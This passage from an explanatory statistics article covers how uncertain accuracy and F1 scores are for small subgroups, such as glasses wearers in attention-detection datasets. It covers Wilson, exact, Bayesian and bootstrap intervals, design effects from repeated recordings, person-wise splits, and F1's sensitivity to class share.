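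The differences could also come from the individuals who happened to be in the test sets. The Korean score for wearers comes from a single student, so any effect of glasses is hard to separate from the student's other characteristics. That student may have an expressive face, a good webcam or a habit of looking away when bored. In the researchers' plot of the glasses features, the Korean recordings formed 15 separate clusters, one for each person, and the wearers' clusters were not set apart from the others. The features seem to capture a good deal about who the person is, so adding them could change particular people's scores for reasons unrelated to glasses.

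The task might matter too. Wearers did worse in Colorado, where students were reading, and better in three collections where they were watching videos. Glasses may matter more for reading, which involves small, regular eye movements. But wearers also did worse in EngageNet, where students were watching videos. Differences in labeling might explain this exception, since the labels came from a questionnaire in EngageNet and from outside annotators in DAiSEE. An annotator may find it harder to judge whether someone is bored if a reflection hides their eyes, so glasses could affect the labels as well as the model. These explanations can't be tested with only five collections that differ in task, setting and labeling all at once.

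Chance alone would also explain why some collections favored one group and some the other. If glasses made no difference and each collection were equally likely to favor either group, five collections would split three to two, in either direction, in 20 of the 32 possible combinations, or 62.5% of the time. Even all five favoring the same group would happen by chance one time in 16.

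## How uncertain is an accuracy measured on few people?

Suppose ten people with glasses each supply one recording, and a model labels eight correctly. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but another ten wearers might have given 60% or 100%. We can calculate how large such differences are likely to be if the ten are a random sample of the wearers who will use the system and their results are independent. Each student in the attention study supplied many recordings, which makes the calculation harder, so this section considers only the case of one result per person.

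### The standard error

Let p be the model's true accuracy for wearers, and score each person 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from p, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of right answers among n people has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

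standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 12.6 percentage points with 10 people and 4 points with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, and only members of the subgroup count.

### Where the textbook interval fails

With many people, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Nobody knows p, so the usual textbook interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, uses the measured accuracy p̂ in its place:

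p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 8 right out of 10, this interval runs from 55% to 105%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For 3 right out of 3, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and shows no uncertainty, even though the model was tested on only three people.

The zero-width interval is the more serious fault because it occurs most often with good models. A model that is right 95% of the time will get all ten people right in 60% of ten-person tests, and the Wald interval will then miss the true value. The interval's *coverage*, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, is only 40% here instead of the intended 95%.

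*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic and that the common rules about when it is safe can't be trusted. Textbooks usually warn against the interval for small samples, but adding people can also make its coverage worse. If the true accuracy is 80%, a 95% Wald interval contains it 94.6% of the time with 30 people and about 93% of the time with 98, because the number of right answers is always a whole number, so the interval's limits move in jumps.

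### The Wilson interval

In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed a different way to use the same approximation. For every possible true accuracy p, calculate the standard error that p itself would produce, and keep p if the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. This leads to a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4),

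where x is the number right and z is 1.96.

For 8 out of 10, the interval is centered on (8 + 1.92)/(10 + 3.84), or 71.7%, and extends 22.7 points either side, from 49.0% to 94.3%. We can check the lower limit by assuming the true accuracy is 49%. The standard error is then 15.8 points, and 1.96 times that is 31 points, which is the distance from 49% to the measured 80%. For 3 out of 3, the interval runs from 44% to 100%.

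The middle of the interval is below 80% because the formula in effect adds almost four imaginary people, half of them right and half wrong (Kahouadji, 2025, *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*). A shortcut is therefore to add two right answers and two wrong ones, then use the simpler Wald formula. Eight out of ten becomes 10 out of 14, which gives an interval of 48% to 95%. The shortcut's interval can still go past 100%, as it does for 3 out of 3.

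### The exact interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval, usually called the exact interval, avoids the normal approximation and uses the binomial probabilities themselves. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of 2.5%:

sum over k from x to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.025,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Its upper limit is the accuracy at which a result as bad as the observed one, or worse, would have a probability of 2.5%, so the sum there runs from 0 to x. For 8 out of 10, the limits are 44.4% and 97.5%. Software usually has to find them, but a perfect score needs only a calculator. The chance of 3 right out of 3 is p³, so the lower limit is the cube root of 0.025, or 29.2%. The upper limit is 100%.

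The exact interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated that it is wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/n on average, which is one percentage point with 100 people but roughly ten with 10. Critics call the extra width wasteful because the coverage is often well above 95%. According to Thulin, some regulators require the exact interval anyway, which makes sense when overstating a system's accuracy would be worse than reporting it less precisely.

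### The rule of three

When a model makes no errors on a subgroup, there is a simple way to find how high its error rate could still be. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = −3.0. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n.

If a model is right about all 30 wearers tested, its error rate could still be 10%. Even after 300 right answers in a row, the rate could be 1%.

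The rule is well known in drug safety, where researchers need to estimate how common a side effect might be when no patient in a trial had it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* also recommends it for subgroups of patients by age and gender. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* limits it to samples of more than 30, because in smaller samples it overestimates the upper limit on the error rate. With 10 people it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact equation gives 26%, and with 3 people it gives 100% instead of 63%.

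The rule puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong on one side, while the exact interval allows 2.5% on each side, so the exact limit for a perfect score is closer to 3.7/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a more general formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, for instance, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

### The Bayesian Beta interval

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test. The simplest prior treats all accuracies from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After x right answers out of n, the updated distribution is

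Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x),

and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. This gives 48% to 94% for 8 out of 10, nearly the same as the Wilson interval, and 40% to 99% for 3 out of 3.

Unlike a confidence interval, a credible interval permits direct probability statements about the tested model's accuracy. If the model is right for 3 out of 3 people, a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%, that its true accuracy is below 50%. That probability is only as reliable as the prior, which matters a great deal with three people because it counts as much as two more people, one right and one wrong.

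Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior for small evaluations of language models. When the uniform prior was wrong in their tests, for example because nearly all the models were good, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew. A narrower prior could give a narrower interval, but it would need to be justified, and a developer's confidence in their own product is a poor justification. Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a right answer and half a wrong one, whereas the uniform prior adds one of each.

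### How width depends on the number of people

This table gives 95% intervals for a model that is correct for about 80% of the people tested, or for two out of three in the smallest group. Widths are in percentage points.

| People tested | Right | Wilson interval | Wilson width | Exact width | Wald width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 21% to 94% | 73 | 90 | 107 |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 45 | 53 | 50 |
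| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The choice of method hardly changes the width of the interval with 100 people or more. With ten people, even the narrowest of these intervals is too wide to distinguish a model that is right half the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

If the model is right about everybody, only the lower limit is of interest:

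| People tested, all right | Rule of three | Wilson | Exact | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 43.9% | 29.2% | 39.8% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 72.2% | 69.2% | 71.5% |
| 30 | 90.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 300 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The test sets in the attention study had one, two, three, four and eight wearers. If each wearer had supplied one recording and the model had been right every time, the exact lower limits on its accuracy would have been 2.5%, 16%, 29%, 40% and 63%. Only the limit for eight wearers is above 50%, so a perfect score on any of the smaller test sets could not have ruled out a model that does no better than a coin toss.

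### The bootstrap

Many researchers use the *bootstrap*, which needs no formula and works for almost any score. To get an interval for ten people, a program draws ten names at random from those ten, putting each name back before the next draw, so some people can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score for this new group, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

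The method treats the people tested as a stand-in for everyone who might have been tested. That is reasonable with several hundred people, but with three the results can be absurd. If the model was right about all three, every new group also scores 100%, and the interval has zero width. If it was right about two of the three, 1 in 27 new groups (3.7%) contains only the person it got wrong, which is enough to push the lower limit to 0%. The interval then runs from 0% to 100%, so changing one answer takes it from zero width to the full range.

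Resampling also can't add kinds of people who were never tested. If none of the three wearers had strongly reflective lenses, nobody in the 10,000 new groups will have them either.

Resampling the whole test set instead of each subgroup can also leave a subgroup without a score. The Korean test set had one wearer among three people, so about 30% of the new groups would have no wearer and no score for wearers. *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing subgroups in medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), handles a similar problem. When a score needs both positive and negative cases and there are few of them, the toolbox fixes the number of each in every draw. This prevents undefined scores but adds no information about the subgroup. For accuracy, the toolbox uses the Wilson interval.

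Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap for small groups, but Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, recommend it to education researchers who can't collect more data. The disagreement is limited, because Choi and colleagues reserve the bootstrap for scores that aren't simple proportions and use a variant that corrects for skew. But they demonstrated it on 3,630 students, with 1,249 in the smaller group, so their results don't show that it works for a group of ten. The correction also can't help with a perfect score, because there is no variation to correct.

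### How often the intervals contain the true value

Researchers measure coverage by simulation. They choose a true accuracy, generate many test results from it, calculate an interval for each, and count how many intervals contain the true accuracy.

Averaged over the range of possible accuracies, Wald intervals from small samples contain the true accuracy less often than their stated level, while Wilson intervals contain it about as often as stated. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that with 20 results, mean coverage is 85.1% for 95% Wald intervals and 95.3% for 95% Wilson intervals. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each. Even with 100 questions, the Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short in small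 samples, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated level.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the Wald interval is fine with thousands of questions, but they decline to name a number above which it becomes safe. They argue that no threshold is needed, because the better methods take no more effort and do no worse in large samples. This is hard to dispute for accuracy, since one standard function call gives a Wilson interval.

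Average coverage hides how intervals perform at high accuracies, which matter most for good systems. For a true accuracy of 95% and ten people, the Wald interval's coverage is 40%, as calculated above, while the Wilson interval's is 91% and the exact interval's is 99%. Kahouadji therefore checked each combination of sample size from 1 to 100 and true value from 1% to 99% separately. The 95% Wald interval reached 95% coverage in about 14% of the combinations, the Wilson interval in about 61%, and the shortcut with four added answers in about 75%. This count understates how well the Wilson interval performs, because it treats coverage of 94.9% as a failure just like coverage of 40%. The Wilson interval is designed to reach its stated coverage on average, so it falls slightly short in many combinations.

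In a September 2026 simulation, Adu Bonsu (*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*) tested 95% Wald intervals for an index that combines a subgroup's death rate with how differently two models perform on it. The intervals covered the true value 91.4% of the time in subgroups of 10, 92.9% in subgroups of 25, and 95.6% in subgroups of 200. These results support the general point that Wald intervals are less reliable in small subgroups. Because they are for this index rather than accuracy, they don't show that a Wald interval for accuracy has close to 95% coverage with ten people.

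Choi and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers report no interval. In one setting, 10 of 1,000 students belonged to a small group, 30% of the students in each group were positive cases, and the program was wrong 10% of the time for everyone. The team compared the groups' false-positive rates, the share of negative cases that the program wrongly flags. Over 100 simulated tests, the middle 90% of the gaps ran from −11.5 to +18.8 percentage points, although the true gap was zero.

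The range is so wide because a group of ten with 30% positives has only seven negatives. Its false-positive rate can only be 0%, 14%, 29% and so on. In 48% of such tests, there would be no false positives among the seven, and the program would seem never to flag anyone in the small group wrongly.

### What no interval covers

All these intervals describe only the error that arises because the researchers happened to test these people and not others from the same population. Sutariya and Petersen say this about the intervals in their toolbox. Other errors can be larger, and testing more people doesn't reduce them.

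Wrong labels can bias a measured accuracy, and testing more people narrows the interval without removing the bias. For example, students who report their own mind wandering may misjudge it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, but 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The model will agree with the labels in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. With 300 people, the Wilson interval around 82% runs from 77% to 86%, which excludes the true accuracy of 90%. With ten people, the interval would probably be wide enough to include it.

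Volunteers may also differ from future users, as in the earlier example of wearers who all had thin, non-reflective lenses. Choi and colleagues note that education researchers often recruit whoever is easiest to reach, which tends to leave out minority groups.

Conditions of use can also differ from test conditions. A model tested in a bright laboratory may be used on students who work at night with a lamp behind them. Adu Bonsu calculated the index for each of 145 hospitals and got values from 0.032 to 0.394. Chance explains some of that spread, since hospitals needed only 50 test patients to be included, but an interval calculated from all the hospitals together could still be a poor guide to any one of them.

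The confidence interval applies to one trained model. Retraining it with another random seed gives a somewhat different model with a different accuracy. Many papers report this *run-to-run spread*, the variation in a score across retrained versions tested on the same people, as a plus-or-minus figure after the score. The spread doesn't measure how much the score would change with other people, though it is easily mistaken for a confidence interval. If ten retrained versions all got the same three wearers right, the spread would be zero, but the exact lower limit for each version would still be 29%.

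## Why do many recordings of the same few people add little?

The Korean test set in the attention study contains 241 recordings of three people, about 80 each, and only one of the three wore glasses. If the recordings were independent, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a 95% Wilson interval of about 74% to 85%, but recordings of the same person are not independent.

A model tends to get one person's recordings all right or all wrong, because much of what makes a recording easy or hard stays the same. The student has the same lenses and face in every clip, and usually the same room, lamp and webcam. If the lenses reflect the screen in the first clip, they will probably reflect it in the eightieth too, and the model may make the same mistake each time. Another recording of that student therefore adds little to what the earlier ones showed.

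### The design effect

Score each recording 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scores vary partly because the model works better for some people than for others, and partly because its results for one person differ from recording to recording. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people:

ρ = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people).

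The model works equally well for everyone if ρ is 0, and is either always right or always wrong about a given person if ρ is 1. For an overall accuracy of 80%, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If ρ is 0.3, the variance between people is 0.3 × 0.16, or 0.048, so the standard deviation of accuracy across people is about 22 percentage points.

ρ is also the correlation between two recordings of the same person. Suppose a person supplies m recordings and each score has variance σ². The variance of the sum contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of recordings. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average:

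σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, the number of times larger the variance is than it would be with independent recordings. Averaging over k people divides the variance by k and leaves the factor unchanged. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, is therefore

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of k/ρ, the number of people divided by ρ. Even a small ρ matters when each person supplies many recordings. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which a ρ of 0.01 makes the standard error 4% larger with 10 observations per cluster and 3.3 times as large with 1,000.

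*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many correlated judgments equal a chosen number of independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, it takes 21 recordings from one person to provide as much information as three independent observations, and no number of recordings from that person would provide as much as four.

### What the Korean test set is worth

If we assume a ρ of 0.3, the design effect for the Korean test set is 1 + 79.3 × 0.3, or 24.8, and the 241 recordings are worth about 10 independent observations. A thousand recordings from each of the three people would still be worth only 10. The result depends on ρ, but more people would help at any of these values:

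| Assumed ρ | Worth of 241 recordings from 3 people | Worth of 240 recordings from 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 134 | 224 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 141 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 33 |

At a ρ of 0.3 and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error for the three people is 12.8 points, five times what it would be with independent recordings. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of ±25 points, but this is valid only if we know ρ. Usually we have to estimate the variation between people from the people tested, and three are too few to estimate it well. If people's accuracies follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation calculated from three people will be less than a third of the true value about one time in ten.

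Statisticians allow for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which depends on the number of people minus one. The multiplier is 2.05 for 30 people, 2.26 for 10, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. There is no multiplier for one person, because we can't estimate how much people differ from only one of them. We could use the recordings of the only Korean wearer to measure quite precisely how well the model works for that student in that room, but not to estimate how much its accuracy varies among wearers.

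In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) applies both corrections by multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the larger multiplier. This reduces the Korean test set's effective size from about 10 observations to 2. The Wilson interval around an accuracy of 80% then runs from 22% to 98%.

The same data can also have different effective sample sizes for different questions. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. In attention detection, both m and ρ can differ between accuracy and recall, because recall uses only the positive recordings.

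### Run-to-run spread and variation between people

The plus-or-minus figures that Bodonhelyi and colleagues report show how much scores varied across five training runs. For the wearers in Colorado, F1 was 24.6% ± 3.0, but the 3.0 does not measure how much F1 would change with three other wearers.

An invented example shows how misleading a small figure of this kind can be. Researchers train a model five times and test each version on wearers A, B and C. They later add wearer D, whose lenses reflect a lot of light. The table gives accuracy in percent.

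| Training run | A | B | C | Average of three | D | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 91.0 | 50 | 80.8 |
| 2 | 93 | 91 | 90 | 91.3 | 52 | 81.5 |
| 3 | 94 | 89 | 90 | 91.0 | 51 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 92 | 90 | 90 | 90.7 | 51 | 80.8 |
| 5 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 91.0 | 51 | 81.0 |

With three wearers, the researchers would report 91.0% ± 0.2. Adding a fourth wearer lowers the score to 81.0% ± 0.3. This 10-point drop is about forty times the reported spread, but the new result looks just as precise.

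More training runs would not help. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a similar limit for language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Asking every question repeatedly averages out the variation in the answers, but not the variation from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly over the whole range, unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance.

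Some studies choose new people to test on for each seed, so their plus-or-minus figures reflect differences between people as well as between training runs. *Cylindrical Geodesic Flow Matching for Quasiperiodic Physiological Signal Transformation* (2026) did this four times, testing each time on five of the 20 people in a collection of pulse recordings. Changing the test group is more informative than retraining alone, but random groups of five from the same 20 people usually overlap, so the four results are not fully independent.

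### Corrections that need more than a few people

The simplest correction is to calculate one score per person and treat those scores as the data. In the invented example, A, B and C averaged 93%, 90% and 90%. With the multiplier of 4.30, the interval is 87% to 95%. This reflects the uncertainty much better than ± 0.2, but it is still too narrow if wearers like D are common, because the first three happened to be alike. Including D widens the interval to 49% to 113%, although a score above 100% is impossible. If one wearer in ten had lenses like D's, 73% of random groups of three would include none of them.

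*Clustered standard errors* keep the individual recordings but allow for their correlation. Subtract the overall average from each score, add up these deviations for each person, and square each person's total. In its simplest form,

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared totals),

where n is the number of recordings. If a person's results are independent, their deviations largely cancel. If the model is wrong about the same person again and again, the deviations add up and the standard error grows.

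With one person, however, the deviations always add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero when we know least about other people. With three people who supply equal numbers of recordings, it gives a value 18% smaller than the ordinary standard error of their three averages, even before we consider the multiplier.

The bootstrap can also resample whole people, keeping all of a person's recordings together. Anglin simulated tests with 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a true score of 90% and a ρ of about 0.11. Intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true score only about 65% of the time. Resampling whole people did better, but its intervals contained the true score less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people and never reached 95%. Anglin got close to 95% by also resampling texts within each person and adding an imaginary person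 with one right and one wrong answer. The Wilson interval with both corrections for clustering also worked well. The smallest simulated test had five people, so the simulations don't show that either method works for three.

A *mixed model* separately estimates the variance between people and the variance among each person's recordings. It can handle unequal numbers of recordings per person and account for other attributes, such as the type of computer. But its estimate of how much wearers differ from one another still comes from the wearers tested, unless the analyst assumes that they differ as much as other people do. That assumption is doubtful because lenses vary so much.

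Testing more people without glasses does little to solve the problem. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) examined comparisons in which a treatment applies to whole clusters, much as wearing glasses applies to all of a person's recordings. When only a few clusters received the treatment, some standard methods far too often found differences that did not exist, while another hardly ever did. A test set like Colorado's has this imbalance, with three wearers among 13 people.

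### Clustered errors in tests of language models

Miller's paper brought clustered standard errors to the attention of people who test language models. Many of these tests ask several questions about the same passage of text, so each passage corresponds to a person and its questions to that person's recordings. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, it was only 1.10 times as large.

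Later researchers have mostly supported Miller's warning, but they have found that the remedy, clustered standard errors, needs many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that intervals based on clustered standard errors still contained the true accuracy too rarely. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy contained it at the right rate at every test size. Because the simulated data came from that same model, it had an advantage and might do less well on real tests.

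How much clustering matters varies greatly between tests. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, each rule produces about 45 questions. The measured ρ was about 0.9, so roughly 5,000 questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, too wide to separate the three leading models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers to 120 prompts had a ρ of 0.258 and gave as much information as 407 independent answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found practically no effect in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, because few of the votes shared a prompt.

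*Who Gets Named* also points out that clustering can help when researchers compare models on the same prompts, because a hard prompt is hard for all of them and its difficulty partly cancels out. Comparing two attention models on the same students has the same benefit, but comparing wearers with other students does not, because each student belongs to only one group.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how reliable 95% intervals are with very few clusters. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu drew sets of 40 tasks from a few projects at a time and calculated the intervals by resampling whole projects. The intervals contained the score on all 500 tasks 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one.

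Qiu then estimated ρ from the results of ten earlier AI systems on the same tasks and used it to widen the ordinary intervals. Coverage rose to 94% or 95%, even with one project. Researchers with a single glasses wearer could in principle use a ρ estimated in a larger study. But it would be a much less certain substitute, because it would come from different wearers, cameras and a different task, whereas Qiu's earlier systems had attempted the same tasks.

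The practice is spreading slowly. *evalci* (2026) offers Miller's methods as free software and notes that researchers still mostly report scores without error bars. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

### Testing on people the model already knows

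The similarity between one person's recordings can also make the score too high. In a *record-wise split*, developers randomly divide recordings between the training and test sets, so most people appear in both. A model can then learn to recognize a person and repeat the answer it learned for them. A *person-wise split* prevents this by keeping all of a person's recordings in the same set.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use four imaginary people to explain the problem. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Someone who has seen records of all four can diagnose any new record of theirs perfectly from its speed. For a new person, speed is a poor guide to the diagnosis in this group, and accuracy would be roughly 50%.

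They then trained a program to recognize six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the smartphone sensors of 30 people. With a record-wise split, the error rate was about 2% even with only two people. With a person-wise split, it was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with 30. They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for medical predictions, and found that 28 had split by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in those papers and 13% in the others. This difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but the split may not explain all of it because the papers studied different conditions.

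More recent studies have found the same problem:

- *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* tested the detection of depression from brain recordings. The score was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random recording from a patient above one from a healthy person. It was 0.9996 with a record-wise split and 0.939 with a person-wise one. A program trained only to recognize individuals, without being told who was depressed, separated patients from healthy people perfectly once the researchers looked up each person's diagnosis.
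- *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* tested a program that reads arm movements from muscle signals. Accuracy was 98.5% when the researchers split short stretches of signal at random, 90.8% when they kept each repetition of a movement together, and 84.7% when they tested on a new session. For new people it was 80.2%.
- *IMU-Bench* (2026) found a case that looked like a person-wise split. A public collection of wrist-sensor data contained the same participant twice under different numbers, once in training and once in the test set. Every model recognized that participant's activities best, with accuracies of 88% to 100%, against 38% to 88% for the other five people tested.

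Record-wise splits remain a concern. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection*, a review of programs that analyze handwriting and drawing, found only four studies that explicitly reported a person-wise split. Bodonhelyi and colleagues used a person-wise split, so their low scores for attention detection are more believable than high scores from a record-wise split would be.

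A record-wise split is sometimes appropriate. If a system will learn from its user before making predictions about that user, Saeb and colleagues recommend training on earlier recordings and testing on later ones. A product that must work for a new student straight away has to be tested on new people.

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little objects to treating person-wise splits as a cure-all. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a program can learn to detect age instead of disease and still seem to work on new people from the same study. Little also warns that person-wise results often vary widely when a study has few participants. Varoquaux agrees with Saeb and colleagues that a program meant for new patients must be tested on new patients, but advises against testing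 on one person at a time and recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. The Korean test set meets that recommendation with three people, who make up 20% of the participants.

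## Why is F1 harder to compare between subgroups than accuracy?

Suppose a model detects 80% of mind wandering and wrongly flags 20% of attentive recordings, both for students with glasses and for students without. Its accuracy is 80% for both groups. But if mind wandering occurs in 10% of the recordings of students with glasses and 50% of the recordings of students without, F1 is 44% for students with glasses and 80% for students without.

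### The same model at different positive shares

F1 can be written in terms of three counts: the real cases the model flags (TP, for true positives), its false alarms (FP) and the real cases it misses (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Let π be the positive share, r the recall and f the false positive rate. As fractions of all recordings, TP is πr, FP is (1 − π)f and FN is π(1 − r), so

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f).

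For the model above, with r = 0.8 and f = 0.2, this gives:

| Positive share | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 80% | 63% | 80% | 71% |
| 10% | 80% | 31% | 80% | 44% |
| 5% | 80% | 17% | 80% | 29% |

F1 falls because precision falls. When there are fewer real cases to find, false alarms make up more of the flags.

Accuracy stays constant here only because the model is right about 80% of positives and 80% of negatives. If those two rates differ, accuracy changes with the share of positives, but it always stays between the two rates. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with a recall of 80% and a *specificity*, the share of negatives correctly left unflagged, of 90%. As the positive share falls from 50% to 0.1%, accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, while F1 drops from 84.2% to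 1.6%.

This probably explains the Korean result in the attention study, where F1 was 24.2% for the one wearer and 13.8% for the two other students. People in that collection supplied similar numbers of recordings, so each of the three had about 80. That means the wearer's mind wandered in about 29% of recordings and the others' in 8%. Only 26.6% of the model's flags for the wearer were right, which is no better than flagging recordings at random. The wearer's higher F1 therefore seems to come from more frequent mind wandering rather than better detection.

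The calculation is less certain for Colorado, where F1 was 24.6% for the three wearers and 53.1% for the ten others. If the wearers supplied an average number of recordings, about 70 in total, then 16% of their recordings were positive, against 38% of the others'. A model that treated both groups the same way would then have had an F1 of about 33% for wearers, so the difference in positive share would account for about 20 of the 28.5 points between the groups. If the wearers supplied 92 recordings, it would account for the whole gap. Bodonhelyi and colleagues don't give the number of recordings from each subgroup, so we can't tell how much of the gap it explains.

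*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that the share of positive cases can even change which model looks better. Suppose model A has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and model B has 60% and 5%. When 50% of cases are positive, A has the higher F1, 82% against 73%. When 10% are positive, B has the higher F1, 59% against 39%. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows that a harder dataset can also produce a higher F1 than an easier one just because more of its cases are positive.

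### Subgroups with only a few positives

Small subgroups often contain very few positives, and F1 then behaves badly even if every subgroup has the same positive share.

If a wearer stays attentive through all ten recordings and the model flags none of them, the model is right every time. But TP, FP and FN are all zero, so F1 is 0/0, which is undefined. If the model raises one false alarm, F1 is 0%. Software often reports 0% in the first case too, which makes a perfect result look like a failure. Baygin and colleagues show that the settings for such cases in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, can change F1 substantially. In one of their examples, the average F1 over several classes was 66.7% or 44.4% for the same predictions, depending on whether the average included a class that never occurred.

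When a subgroup has only one or two positives, F1 is defined, but a single recording can change it greatly. For example, suppose a subgroup has 20 recordings, two of them positive, and the model raises no false alarms. F1 is 0% if the model finds neither positive, 67% if it finds one and 100% if it finds both. Accuracy in the same three cases is 90%, 95% and 100%.

These uneven steps also make F1 too low on average. Suppose the model finds each positive with a probability of 50% and never raises a false alarm. In a very large sample its F1 would be 66.7%. With two positives, it finds neither a quarter of the time, one half of the time and both a quarter of the time, so its average F1 is

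¼ × 0% + ½ × 66.7% + ¼ × 100% = 58.3%.

With ten positives, the average F1 is 65.1%. Average recall is 50% whatever the sample size, and average accuracy doesn't change either. So a model that works equally well for everyone can be expected to have an F1 about eight points lower on a subgroup with two positives than on a large one.

### Pooling counts or averaging scores

Researchers with little data often use *cross-validation*. They divide the data into parts, called folds, and test on each fold a model trained on the rest. For accuracy, averaging over equal folds gives the same result as counting all the right answers together. For F1 it doesn't, as Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, show with a program that sorts news texts:

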